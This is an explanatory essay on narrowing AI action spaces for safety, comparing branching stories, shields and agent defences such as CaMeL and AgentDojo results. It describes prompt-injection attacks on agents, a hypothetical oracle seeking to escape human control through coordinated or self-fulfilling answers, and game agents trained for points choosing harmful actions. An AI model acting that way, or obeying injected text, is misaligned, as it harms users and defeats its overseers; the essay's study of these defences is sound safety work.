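# Narrowing an AI system's action space for safety, and what it costs

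## Action spaces, authored formats and open-ended assistants

The action space of an AI system is the set of things that the system, or the person using it, can do at a given moment. For a chess program it is the list of legal moves, and for a chatbot it is almost any text that someone could write. A developer who wants a safer system can train it to choose better among its actions, or can remove some of them. A ticket machine, for example, never insults a passenger because none of its buttons leads to an insult. Narrowing an action space for safety makes an AI product somewhat more like the ticket machine, and the obvious worry is that people want better conversation than such a product can offer.

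The term "action space" comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. Farama's *Spaces*, the documentation for the standard software library Gymnasium, explains that every simulated environment must declare its action space. If an environment declares three actions, a program trained in it cannot learn a fourth. *ProbGuard* (2025), a paper on monitoring AI agents, applies the same idea to language models, the text-producing programs behind today's chatbots. It describes an agent as moving between states by taking actions from an available set, A. The model picks each action with a probability that depends on what has happened so far. In these terms, safety training changes the probabilities, which can leave an action very unlikely but still possible, while narrowing removes actions from A so that the model cannot take them.

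An interactive product has two action spaces, the person's input and the system's output, and a developer can narrow either one while leaving the other open. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer-service chatbot that accepts any request in ordinary language but can respond in only three ways: fetch a link to the customer's last order, point to the password settings, or point to the payment settings. The language model translates each request into one of these actions. A story app can do the reverse, with a model writing each paragraph largely unrestricted and the reader choosing from three buttons below it.

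Harm to the reader comes mostly through the output, so narrowing the output is more urgent than narrowing the input. The input still matters because attackers work through it, and because a text box lets a child type things that nobody planned to answer. Choosing from a menu isn't always worse for the user than typing freely. Arinbjarnar, Barber and Kudenko, in *A Critical Review of Interactive Drama Systems*, pointed out that the software of their day understood only some sentences, so players who typed freely had to guess which ones. Language models have largely removed that problem, but the review also noted that a menu can show people options they would not have thought of, which is still true.

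### Five formats, from a fixed script to an agent with tools

Suppose a publisher makes a mystery app for thirteen-year-olds. A silver cup vanishes from a school's trophy cabinet the night before sports day, and the player, a pupil at the school, questions the caretaker, the coach and the captain of the losing team. The publisher wants no sexual content, no characters who harm themselves, no usable advice on picking locks, and no child left worse off for having played. The case is realistic, since the chatbot company Character.AI moved its under-18 users from open-ended chat towards guided stories in late 2025. The publisher could build the app in five ways, listed here from most closed to most open.

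| Format | What the player may enter | What the system may produce |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed branching script | One of the options on the screen | Passages the author wrote, linked as the author chose |
| Free text matched to authored replies | Anything | Passages the author wrote, selected by software |
| Generated text inside an authored plot | Options or free text | New sentences, about events on the author's list |
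| Open chat | Anything | Any text |
| Agent with tools | Anything | Any text, and actions outside the conversation |

In the branching script, the player taps "Ask the caretaker about his keys" and reads the page for that choice. Riedl and Bulitko's *Interactive Narrative* gives the Choose-Your-Own-Adventure novels as the classic case. People write every possible route by hand, which preserves the author's vision exactly, but the amount of writing can grow exponentially with the number of choices. In principle, an editor can read the whole app before any child does.

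With matched replies, the player types "did you lock the cabinet?" and software picks one of the caretaker's forty written answers. *An Oz-Centric Review of Interactive Drama and Believable Agents* (Mateas, 1999) describes an early version in which people talked to Albert Einstein, played by an actor. The system turned each spoken question into text and played the best-fitting clip from a stock of shots. Such a system can only produce sentences that someone has approved, but it can produce one at a terrible moment. For example, the player might type that her father hit her last night, and the caretaker might reply, "I wouldn't know anything about that, I was in the boiler room."

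When the plot is authored and the text is generated, the author and the model control different levels of the story. In *Emergent Narrative, Social Immersion and "Storification"*, Aylett distinguishes three levels: the overall plot, the sequences of action that carry it out, and physical behaviour, including the exact words spoken. Human improvisers often work with the upper levels fixed and the lower ones free. In the app, the author would decide that the keys turn up behind the boiler, that nobody gets hurt and that the coach confesses, and a language model would write what the coach says. Mateas saw the difficulty well before such models existed. An author can ask for a specific love story, one similar to it, or one that merely sounds like the author's own work, and with each step it becomes less clear what the author still controls.

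These three formats are author-bounded, meaning a human author fixes in advance which events, choices or replies are possible. Open chat has no such limits. A player can ask a general assistant to run a school mystery, and the assistant may do it very well, but only its training and any filters around it make it treat a question about diet pills differently from a question about the cup. A system like this, which accepts any text and may answer with any text, is an open-ended assistant.

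An agent with tools can also act, for example by messaging classmates to join the investigation, searching the web for pictures of clues, or buying the next chapter. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes general-purpose agents, which may edit files, run commands and use the internet, from domain-specific agents, which have only the tools for a fixed range of tasks, such as looking up and refunding airline tickets. The last row of the table therefore describes the most open kind of agent. An agent with two tools and a few canned replies has a smaller action space than any open chat.

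### Guarantees and measured failure rates

A guarantee states that a named bad outcome cannot happen under stated assumptions. One example is "No child will read a description of suicide in this app, provided the app displays only the 600 pages that the editor approved and the editor read them properly." A measured failure rate, such as "The caretaker described suicide in two of 10,000 test conversations", is a different kind of claim, even if the rate is very low.

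Hong and colleagues found that, on a benchmark of simulated customer-service work, replacing GPT-4o with the stronger GPT-5 cut the share of runs that broke a security or safety rule from 52% to 20%. Newer models may well do better again, but a lower rate doesn't let a company rule out a single irreversible transaction. For example, one of the rules forbids cancelling a flight that the passenger has already flown. A model instructed to follow this rule does so most of the time, while a check inside the cancellation function enforces it whatever the model tries. Across three sets of rules, one of which they had to generate with a language model, the researchers judged that ordinary program code could enforce 93 of 126 requirements. The rest concerned such things as tone, invented facts and common sense, which are a large part of what a children's publisher would worry about.

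A low failure rate is less reassuring for a large operator than for a small one. If one session in 100,000 goes badly and children play 50,000 sessions a day, the publisher should expect a bad session every other day. Even after 3,000 test sessions without a failure, the publisher can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about one in 1,000. That bound also assumes that real players behave like the testers, and some won't, such as a thirteen-year-old who spends an evening trying to make the coach swear.

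A guarantee is only as reliable as its assumptions. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on agent safety, uses the engineering term "operational design domain" for the conditions under which a guarantee was derived. It observes that software that detects unusual inputs doesn't establish whether those conditions still hold. If a nine-year-old picks up her brother's tablet, the guarantee about the 600 pages still holds, but the editor judged those pages suitable for a different reader.

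Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who are security researchers, judge that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer meaningful and reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences rely on the current class of language models. Their concern is prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. They propose building agents that cannot carry out arbitrary tasks.

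A guarantee may cover the words shown, the events that occur, the actions taken in the world, or the effects on the user, and securing one does not secure the others. The same researchers give an example in which the assistant's actions are protected but its words are not. An assistant must send today's schedule to the user's boss, and it fixes its plan before reading anything: open the calendar, then email this one address. A malicious calendar entry can no longer add a recipient or start another task, but it can still rewrite the body of the email. Similarly, an app can control events without controlling the words that describe them. The mystery app may keep a record in which the caretaker is alive and well, while the child reads a generated paragraph in which he falls off the gymnasium roof.

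Effects on the user are the hardest to cover, because they depend on how a person interprets the words. Good evidence comes from the Oz Project, a Carnegie Mellon University group led by Joseph Bates from the late 1980s, which built animated characters called Woggles. Wardrip-Fruin (2008) recounts in *EP 8.4* that a programming error made one Woggle occasionally bang its head on the ground. Viewers invented psychological explanations, which were always wrong, and found the character more alive because of them. Years later, a company founded by Oz researchers tested a character named Otto on children. When a bug froze part of the program and Otto failed to sing, the children talked about his refusal and drew him as a crybaby, though no author had written him as stubborn. Approving every line in advance therefore doesn't let an editor control what a lonely thirteen-year-old will believe about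 the caretaker.

### Where the comparison with games comes from

The Oz Project was also an early part of a research tradition in which researchers faced this trade-off decades before language models. Wardrip-Fruin traces the idea of interactive drama to Brenda Laurel's 1986 dissertation, which proposed a story world controlled by a "playwright" program, with the user playing a character. Bates and his colleagues first tried the idea without computers, in a studio theatre set up as a bus station. An off-stage director used a chart of possible events to steer three actors through headphones. The participant was told to buy a bus ticket to get to a funeral and ended up in the middle of a knifepoint robbery. Participants found it gripping, but people watching from outside found it slow, and some lost track of events.

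The software version of that director is a drama manager, a program that monitors an interactive story and intervenes to move it towards the author's goals. Roberts and Isbell, in *A Survey and Qualitative Analysis of Recent Advances in Drama Management*, credit Laurel with the idea, while Riedl and Bulitko credit Bates. The two claims are broadly compatible if Laurel supplied the proposal and Bates the research programme. Bates (1993), in *Artificial Intelligence and Interactive Art*, describes the system as the artist's "emissary during interaction", which has to make decisions on the spot that an artist would normally make carefully beforehand.

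Players do as they please, which makes the emissary's job difficult. Aylett calls this problem the narrative paradox, a name already familiar in the field, and later worked on it with Sandy Louchart. A participant needs freedom to act and a story needs a satisfying structure, but each tends to undermine the other. Riedl and Bulitko describe the problem in a way that safety engineers would recognise. They consider all the possible states of a story world, mark one region as bad, and require the software to keep the story's path out of it whatever the player does.

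The comparison with drama managers has limits. When a drama manager fails, a player gets bored, and a designer can tolerate that occasionally. Many drama managers also aim for stories that score well on the author's scale, which is closer to raising the rate of good stories than to guaranteeing one.

The player stands to lose agency, the sense that one's choices are one's own and change what happens. Mateas, who also built the interactive drama *Façade*, draws on the scholar Janet Murray in an essay for *Electronic Book Review* to define agency as the feeling that comes from taking actions whose effects relate to one's intention. Having many options is not enough to produce this feeling. The adventure game *Zork Grand Inquisitor* has a world full of objects but gives players little reason to prefer one action to another, so they wander about trying odd combinations. The shooting game *Quake*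 lets players do little except run and fire, but it gives them a strong sense of agency because nothing in its world makes them want to do anything else.

### The question and the rival answers

The people best placed to answer disagree about whether author-bounded formats give stronger guarantees than open-ended assistants, and about what users, authors and developers give up for them. This is partly because they have different products in mind.

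Hong and colleagues are the most optimistic about narrowing. In their experiments, checks written in code eliminated a large class of violations, while utility, the share of legitimate tasks that a system still completes, held steady or rose. They suggest that a blocked agent gets a clear signal and tries something permitted. If that carried over to other products, narrowing would cause little loss of utility. But it may not carry over to a conversation with a suspicious caretaker, which lacks the short list of right answers that booking a flight has.

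Researchers on interactive stories have mostly expected the author's control to reduce the player's autonomy, and Roberts and Isbell call this trade-off unavoidable. Mateas gives a reason to think that the loss depends on design, since a small action space that fits the situation may feel freer than a large one that doesn't. Arinbjarnar and colleagues make a similar point with Laurel's example that nobody resents gravity in a game.

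Others would leave the action space open and improve how the system behaves within it. Aylett proposed dropping the fixed plot and letting stories emerge from well-made characters, as they do from a football match, but admitted that a story might not emerge. The counterpart in AI is to train a model well and trust it with open chat. The fall from 52% to 20% supports that approach, though it shows only a reduced rate. Training also has a practical advantage over the bounded app, because it can still protect a child who gets bored with the missing cup and opens a general chatbot on the same tablet, where none of the publisher's guarantees apply.

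## Fixed menus and branching stories

Of the five formats, the fixed script lets a publisher promise the most about the words a child will read. It is usually a branching story graph, which Riedl and Bulitko describe as a set of nodes joined by arrows. Each node is a written passage, such as a page of a gamebook, and each arrow is a choice the reader can make. In the mystery app, one node might be the page where the caretaker finds the cabinet empty, with arrows to the boiler room, the gym and the head teacher's office. The software keeps track of which node the player has reached, shows its text and waits for a tap.

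The software never writes its own sentences, so the guarantee about the editor's approved pages covers everything a child can read in the app. An attacker can't make the app produce a new sentence either, because each tap sends only an option number.

### Counting pages and paths

An editor can read every page only if there aren't too many. Suppose the mystery has ten successive choices with three options each, and every option leads to a new page. The story is then a tree with one opening page, three pages after the first choice, nine after the second, and so on up to 59,049 endings. The total is (3¹¹ − 1)/2, or 88,573 pages.

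Authors avoid this by letting branches rejoin. Suppose each stage after the opening has only three pages, and the three options on any page lead to the three pages of the next stage. The story then has 1 + (10 × 3) = 31 pages. The player still makes ten three-way choices, so there are still 3¹⁰ possible paths.

| | Full tree | Rejoining branches |
|---|---|---|
| Pages to write and check | 88,573 | 31 |
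| Words, at 200 a page | about 17.7 million | 6,200 |
| Options to check | 88,572 | 84 |
| Paths through the story | 59,049 | 59,049 |

An editor can read the 31 pages in under half an hour, so the publisher can vouch for every page even though nobody will ever read most of the 59,049 paths. Reading them all would take more than four years of full-time work, since they total about 130 million words and an editor reads about 250 words a minute.

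The one advantage of the full tree is that an editor reading any page knows exactly what the child has read before it, because only one route leads there. When branches rejoin, the author writes far less, but the editor no longer knows what the child has read.

### Harmless pages in a harmful order

Suppose that on one page of the mystery, the coach drives the player home because it is raining. Two stages later, he asks her to keep a secret. A page in the next stage reveals that he is planning a surprise party for the caretaker. A player who accepts the lift, agrees to keep the secret and then searches the boiler room never reads that page. In her story, a teacher drives a pupil home and later asks her to keep a secret, and she never finds out why. An editor would probably approve each page on its own but reject this sequence.

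A sequence can also mislead by accident. The line "The caretaker has already explained about the keys" confuses players who never met him, even though it is true for some others.

Editors can catch some of this. Only 435 pairs of pages can turn up in the same playthrough of the 31-page story, and one person could read them all in about twelve hours. Reading every possible set of three would take about four weeks. If somebody thinks to look for routes that include the secret but miss the party, software can also search the whole graph for them. The author can then repair the story by making the secret lead only to the party.

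Harm that builds up over a story is harder to find. If the player loses a friend for being honest at every stage, each page may be realistic, but a child who always picks the honest option is taught ten times not to. Professional authors have built similar patterns into published games. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, labelled the morally significant actions in 25 text adventures by Infocom, the leading company in the genre in the 1980s. They followed expert walkthroughs and found that 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral by their labels.

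### How much ten choices can convey

Information theory gives another measure of how narrow a menu is, the maximum number of bits that choices from it can convey. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. A pick from k options conveys at most log₂ k bits, so n picks convey at most n log₂ k. Ten three-way choices convey at most about 16 bits (10 × 1.585), roughly what a computer uses to store two letters of plain text.

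A fixed menu limits what the chooser can communicate. In the mystery app, the player chooses, so a child can't give the software her address or tell it about her father. If software chooses, the limit applies to the software instead. This works only if the chooser has no other way to communicate. A program that can vary how long it waits before answering, for example, can also send information through the delay.

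Some AI safety researchers have proposed this limit for containing systems far more capable than people. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) cites an early version by Armstrong, Bostrom and Sandberg, who suggested restricting an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions, to answering "yes" or "no". Armstrong and O'Rourke developed the idea into what they call a low-bandwidth oracle in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017).

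The design assumes the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, it wants to escape human control, and at least one message exists that would lead people to release it. The oracle can affect the world only through its answers, so the designers give it a list, L, of permitted answers that contains no such message. To draw up the list, they can choose answers they know or strongly suspect to be safe, or estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones.

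In one of their examples, the oracle picks from a list L of companies the one whose shares it predicts will do best over the next week. Its reward is (|L| − r)/(|L| − 1), where |L| is the number of companies and r is its choice's final rank. With five companies, naming the best performer earns 1, the third best earns 0.5 and the worst earns 0. When the week ends, the oracle receives its reward and the episode is over.

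The design depends on the oracle optimizing only for the current episode. An oracle that also optimized for later episodes could give a series of answers that were each harmless but together did damage. This is the same problem as the coach's secret, except that an adversary now arranges the pages. Armstrong and O'Rourke show that using several oracles creates this problem too. Suppose the designers consider any message of up to 5 bits safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. This is safe if people can check and reward the first half before the second oracle starts. Otherwise each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message.

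*Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that an oracle blind to the effects of its own predictions is unlikely to arise by default, and that nobody knows how to set up training to make one more likely. This matters because restricting the answers was meant to make the oracle's goals unimportant, but over a series of questions the safety argument depends on those goals again. It is also doubtful that a fixed list of answers would keep a very capable system safe, since its designers would have to guess what a system much cleverer than they are could achieve with a few words. Asking only one yes-or-no question largely avoids both problems.

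The low-bandwidth oracle is also much less useful. *Contest*, a call for good questions to put to such oracles, concedes that people can no longer ask whatever they like or hold a long discussion to clarify what they meant.

### Small menus with large effects

The bit limit counts possible messages and ignores their consequences. The answer to "Shall we launch the missiles?" is one bit.

A less obvious danger is that giving an answer can make it true. Armstrong and O'Rourke simulated 26 fictional companies whose investors and customers read an oracle's profit forecasts. Once a forecast was public, a company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60% of the forecast. A company on course to earn 6 would earn 7.8 after a forecast of 6, so the honest forecast would be wrong. A forecast of 10.5 would be exactly right, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. An oracle rewarded for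 the accuracy of its public forecasts would have reason to forecast 10.5, raising the company's profit by 75%. For such cases the researchers tested a different design, which rewards the oracle only when nobody sees its answer. They warn against asking low-bandwidth oracles questions where giving an answer can make an unlikely outcome likely.

Recommenders, the programs that pick the next video or article for a user, are an everyday example of this objection. A recommender can only choose an item, yet many people worry about its influence. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe news aggregators as very weak manipulative oracles because they deliver news that reinforces what users already think, but they mention this only as an illustration and didn't test it.

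A recommender that picks 50 items a day from a pool of 1,000 can convey about 500 bits a day, or 180,000 a year, compared with 16 for one playthrough of the mystery app. It can also use the user's response to each item to choose the next. The items may come from strangers, and no editor may have read them.

The objection does show that a short list of actions can have large effects. The guarantee about words still holds, since the child can read only the 31 approved pages, whoever picks them. But a publisher could still do harm with approved pages. Suppose the app released a new episode every evening, let software choose among three approved endings, and rewarded it whenever the child came back the next day. The software might well learn which children return after a cliffhanger at bedtime. The publisher can prevent this by having the author decide which ending follows each choice.

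### A menu does not make the chooser good

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which Pan and colleagues published in 2023, consists of 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenes. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025), which uses the benchmark as a test case, explains that the agent reads a scene and chooses from a multiple-choice list, and that the same choice always leads to the same next scene. An agent therefore can't do anything in these games that a human author didn't write. The benchmark's labels record, among other things, lies, thefts, killings, and gains in money and influence.

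In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared several agents on ten of the games. They trained one agent per game by reinforcement learning to maximise points, and another with a penalty for choices that a classifier labelled harmful. They also prompted Llama 2 7B, a small language model from 2023, to pick options, with and without an instruction to behave ethically. The table gives ethical violations relative to an agent that picked at random, which scores 100.

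| Agent | Share of available points | Ethical violations |
|---|---|---|
| Random picks | 12.0% | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7% | 162 |
| Trained for points, with a penalty for harm | 27.7% | 106 |
| Llama 2 | 12.8% | 104 |
| Llama 2, told to behave ethically | 12.4% | 97 |
| Trained for points, then half steered by harm classifiers | 15.6% | 100 |
| Trained for points, then fully steered | 11.9% | 95 |

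The agent trained for points committed 62% more violations than the random picker, though both chose from the same kind of menus. The menus limited it to events that an author had written, but many of those events were bad, and training for points made the agent more likely to choose them.

The last two rows show the researchers' own method, which adjusts a finished agent without retraining it. For each option on the menu, a classifier estimates whether the option involves a particular kind of harm, such as killing. The agent then picks option a with probability

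π(a) = (1 − α) P_agent(a) + α P_classifier(a),

where P_agent is the agent's original preference, P_classifier favours the options that look harmless, and α sets the weight of the classifier. Mujtaba and colleagues present this as better than training with a penalty. Their totals give weak support for that, because half steering cut violations only slightly further than the penalty did and cost the agent nearly half its points. The method did work better against a chosen target. When fully steered away from killing, the agent scored 50 for killing, against 102 for the agent trained with a penalty.

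Steering agents away from one harm sometimes led them to another. Agents that killed less tended to deceive and spy more, which the researchers attribute to how the games are written, since the alternative to killing someone is often to lie to them. An agent that used the benchmark's correct labels to avoid killing still scored 30 for killing, presumably in part because some scenes offered no peaceful option. Whoever writes the menu therefore needs to include acceptable options if the agent is to behave well.

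The Llama 2 results are weak evidence about current assistants, and newer results on these games are limited. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a risk index that includes MACHIAVELLI among six tests. Claude Opus 4.5 had the safest average when the newsletter appeared, at 33.6 on a scale of 0 to 100, but that average doesn't show how the model behaved in MACHIAVELLI.

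*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) gives separate harm scores for more capable models on the 25 Infocom games. Players of these games type commands instead of picking from a menu, though human authors still wrote the possible events. Each model could take up to 500 steps per game, and its harm score is the total severity of its harmful actions, with theft counting 2 and murder 3. With the games' official hint booklets, OpenAI's o3 reached 60% of the progress checkpoints with an average harm score of 17.2 per game, while Grok 4 reached 61% with a score of 31.4. Both have since had successors, so the scores are a poor guide to current models, but they show that two models can make nearly the same progress through the same games while one does almost twice as much harm.

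### Removing the harmful options

Developers can also take the harmful options away from the chooser. Hendrycks and colleagues tried this in the Infocom games, after a team of students had spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code to label what was harmful. In their agent, a small language model proposes commands and a second component, trained by reinforcement learning, gives each command a score Q for how well it should serve the agent's progress. The researchers added an "artificial conscience", a language model trained on everyday moral judgments, which changes the score to

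Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − γ · 1[f(a) > τ].

Here c is the situation, a is the command and f(a) is the conscience's estimate of how immoral the command is. The bracketed term equals 1 if that estimate exceeds a threshold τ, and 0 otherwise. The researchers set γ to 10, a penalty large enough to effectively ban commands above the threshold.

The ban reduced the severity of harm to others from 3.13 to 1.90 per episode, a fall of 39%. (The paper's text gives 64%, which doesn't match its results table.) When the researchers replaced the conscience's predictions with the true labels, harm fell to 0.13, so most of the harm remaining under the ban came from harmful commands the conscience had missed. The conscience's only input was the command, so its prediction for "I open the valve" couldn't account for who was standing underneath.

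The agents' progress barely changed, from 3.68% of the available score before the ban to 3.64% after it. But they got through so little of the games that this is only limited evidence that the ban doesn't hinder progress. Expert walkthroughs that finished the games with few unnecessary immoral actions still scored 14.12 for harm, so an agent barred from every harmful action would probably be unable to finish some of the games.

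Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, reduced harmful commands at an earlier stage, when the agent shortlists what it might do. Any agent needs such a shortlist, because a game such as *Zork I* allows on the order of 10¹⁴ commands at each step. The researchers trained the shortlisting model on records of past play, giving less weight to examples that a moral-judgment model rated as more likely to be bad. Compared with the earlier ban, average harm fell from 1.48 to 1.26, or about 15%, on a scale that ignores severity. Their headline figure of 25% is for harm per unit of progress, and progress rose slightly, from 3.39% to 3.76%. The method makes harmful suggestions less likely but does not rule them out.

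A branching story puts the publisher in a much better position. The 31-page mystery has only 84 options, so an editor can judge each one in context and delete the bad ones. This resembles the experiment with true labels, where harm nearly disappeared, except that the editor may be wrong. Ammanabrolu and colleagues asked crowdworkers to assess 210 moments that the Infocom annotators had labelled. The workers agreed with the annotators on whether an action was good or bad 67% of the time, but on the full label, which also covers who was affected and how severely, only 24% of the time. So two careful editors might well delete different options from the same story.

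## Limits enforced by a separate program

An editor can go through 84 options by hand and delete the bad ones. An agent that drives a car or handles email meets far too many situations for that, so its developers can write a program that runs outside the agent and withholds some actions based on the current situation, even if the agent would prefer them.

Researchers in reinforcement learning call such a program a shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea from earlier work on correcting software as it runs. Before the agent starts learning, its developers write down a safety rule and a rough model of how the world can respond to each action. An algorithm then works out which actions to allow in each situation. It removes an action only if taking it could make a violation unavoidable, even if the violation would come much later.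 In the paper's example, a car heading for a cliff has to brake well before the edge.

### Working backwards from harm

Four states are enough to show the calculation. An agent in the state Calm can stay there or move to Risky. From Risky it can return to Calm or move to Trapped. From Trapped every action, including doing nothing, leads to Harm.

A simple filter would block only the actions that lead directly to Harm. It would let the agent move to Risky and then to Trapped, where it would have to block every action. The shield therefore has to block the step into Trapped.

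To find such steps, the algorithm computes W, the largest set of safe states in which at least one action is certain to keep the agent inside W. It begins with W₀, which contains every state except Harm, and repeatedly throws out the states that offer no such action:

Wₖ₊₁ = { s in Wₖ : for some action a, every outcome of a in s lies in Wₖ }.

The first pass keeps Calm because the agent can stay there, keeps Risky because the agent can return from it, and removes Trapped. The second pass changes nothing, so W contains Calm and Risky. The shield then permits an action only if all its possible outcomes are in W.

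| State | Actions without the shield | Actions with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | Stay, or advance to Risky | Stay, or advance to Risky |
| Risky | Return to Calm, or advance to Trapped | Return to Calm |
| Trapped | Anything, leading to Harm | The agent never gets here |

Banning one useful-looking action lets the developers prove that the agent never reaches Harm and never gets stuck. The agent starts in W, every permitted action keeps it in W, and every state in W has at least one permitted action. The proof holds regardless of what the agent has learned or is trying to do. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shields are no stricter than necessary, since restoring any banned action would risk a violation in some world that fits the developers' model.

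Uncertainty makes a shield much stricter. Suppose that returning from Risky sometimes fails and leaves the agent in Trapped. Risky then has no action that is certain to keep the agent in W, so the algorithm removes Risky too, and the agent must stay in Calm. A one-in-a-million chance of failure has the same effect as a 50% chance, because the calculation depends only on whether an outcome is possible. With the tools in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which are for small simulated worlds, developers can instead set a threshold for the probability of harm. This gives the agent more freedom, but the developers can then promise only that the probability of harm is low.

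Alshiekh and colleagues give a more practical example, a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Water can flow in at up to 2 litres a second, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. Their shield blocks any attempt to open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and the shield counts anything above 99 as too full.

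A shield can act before or after the agent chooses. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, call the first method action masking. If π(a) is the agent's probability of choosing action a, and φ(a) is 1 for permitted actions and 0 for the rest, the masked agent chooses with probability

π′(a) = φ(a) π(a) / Σ φ(b) π(b),

where the sum runs over all the actions b. An agent in Risky that wants to advance with probability 0.9 and return with probability 0.1 will, once masked, return every time. Safety training might have cut the 0.9 to 0.001, but the mask makes it exactly zero. Developers can apply the same mask to the words a language model produces, for instance to force its answer into a fixed format.

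The alternative is to let the agent choose an action and, if it isn't permitted, either substitute one that is or adjust it to the nearest permitted one, such as a gentler turn of the wheel. In the survey's own tests on a simulated pendulum and a simulated drone, all these methods kept the system safe, and substitution gave the best average performance.

An agent that a shield always corrects may never learn to avoid bad actions itself. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that these actions can even be part of the agent's best strategy, because the shield prevents their consequences, so the shield has to stay on after training. If a company later loosens the limits, perhaps because customers complain, the agent could take harmful actions it never learned to avoid.

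### What the designers have to know

The proof needs a correct model of what each action can lead to. Krasowski and colleagues explain that the model may be crude and may predict outcomes that never happen, but it must not leave out anything relevant to safety. The proof also needs reliable labels for harmful states, because the algorithm excludes those states at the start.

A branching story meets the first requirement easily, since the publisher's own software decides what each tap does. In the example of the coach who drives the player home and later asks her to keep a secret, the software could record both events. A shield could then treat "accepted the lift, kept the secret and missed the surprise party" as a forbidden state. It would remove the boiler-room option for players who had accepted the lift and leave it for everyone else. The editor would still have to notice that the combination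 is bad and label it.

Free text makes things harder. If the player can type anything, a child could say at any moment that her father hit her. If none of the caretaker's forty written answers is a decent reply, then in the worst case every state of the story leads to Trapped. The algorithm removes them all, leaving W empty, which means that no version of the app with those replies is safe. The remedy is to add an action that stops the story and shows a screen telling the child how to get help. This would make Trapped a safe state and bring the rest of the story back into W, provided the software recognises what she has typed.

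The publisher could also promise less. Krasowski and colleagues write that engineers often weaken the rule for self-driving cars so that an unavoidable crash caused by another driver doesn't count as a violation. The publisher could similarly guarantee only that the caretaker never brings up violence at home, without promising anything about what happens when the child does.

Open chat meets neither requirement. Nobody has a model that covers every way a child might interpret a newly written sentence, and a list of harmful states would have to describe harmful conversations. Developers can use a classifier to supply the labels, but the proof then covers only the harms the classifier detects. The "artificial conscience" in the Infocom games missed many harmful commands, so it would have been a poor basis for such a proof.

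The calculation can also become too large for a computer. Each yes-or-no fact that the software tracks doubles the number of possible states, so 20 facts give about a million states and 50 give more than 10¹⁵. Krasowski and colleagues judge that the original kind of shield suits only small sets of states.

### Restricting agents with tools

Agents with tools fall between the branching story and open chat. A function that refunds an airline ticket has a few known effects, so a developer can write a rule about who may receive the money. But the agent may also read emails and web pages, and nobody can predict everything they might lead the model to attempt. Security researchers therefore tend to assume the worst about the model and restrict what its attempts can achieve.

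These limits are guided by the principle of least privilege, which is older than language models and means that a program should have only the authority its task requires. An allowlist of tools is the simplest way to apply it. If the mystery app's agent has no function for buying chapters, no message can make it buy one. But an allowlist doesn't limit how often the agent uses a permitted function, so an agent that can buy one chapter can also buy ten.

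A fixed allowlist has to cover everything the product offers, so it is usually longer than a given task requires. Tool Filter, one of the defences published with the AgentDojo benchmark, shortens the list for each request. The model reads the request, picks the tools it will need and loses access to the rest before it opens any email or web page. This fails when the attacker wants to misuse a tool that the task needs. In tests with a small Claude model, *Bounded Agents* (2026) classifies 14 of 18 AgentDojo cases (78%) as ones where the attack and the legitimate task called for the same type of action.

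Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe stricter designs. One is the action-selector pattern, which they illustrate with a customer-service chatbot that has three possible actions. The chatbot is immune to instructions hidden in an order record because the model never receives the results of its actions. For the same reason, an agent built this way can't do anything that depends on those results, such as finding the cheapest flight and booking it.

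The assistant that emailed a schedule to the user's boss followed the plan-then-execute pattern, which allows longer tasks. The agent writes its whole plan before it reads anything untrusted (*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, 2025). The pattern does not protect against harmful instructions in the user's own request, and text the agent reads later can still change the details of a step.

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) also controls those details. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, explains the design clearly. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send a contract to the client named in yesterday's meeting notes.

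1. A "privileged" language model, which sees only the user's request, writes a short program: open the notes, find the client's address, open the contract, send it.
2. A second, "quarantined" model reads the notes and returns an address. It has no tools and can't give instructions to the first model.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and attaches a tag to every piece of data, recording where it came from and who may read it.
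4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a written policy. If the address in the notes belongs to somebody who may not read the contract, it doesn't send the contract.

The tags record where a sentence came from and who may see it, but not whether it is true. If someone has put a false date in the notes, CaMeL may still send a summary containing it to the right person.

### What the restrictions cost

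AgentDojo is the usual test for these designs. It contains 97 tasks and 629 security test cases, in areas such as email, banking and travel booking (*Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, 2026). The most useful recent comparison is *PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested several defences in October 2026 with the same agent model, Gemma 4 31B. The utility figures come from runs without an attacker.

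| Defence | What it does | Attacks that succeed | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool Filter | Picks the tools in advance | 0.95% | 71.1% |
| IPIGuard | Plans the tool calls in advance | 2.58% | 81.4% |
| DRIFT | Plans in advance, then checks departures from the plan | 0.32% | 84.5% |
| PROVISO | Trained controller chooses between two courses of action | 0.28% | 87.6% |

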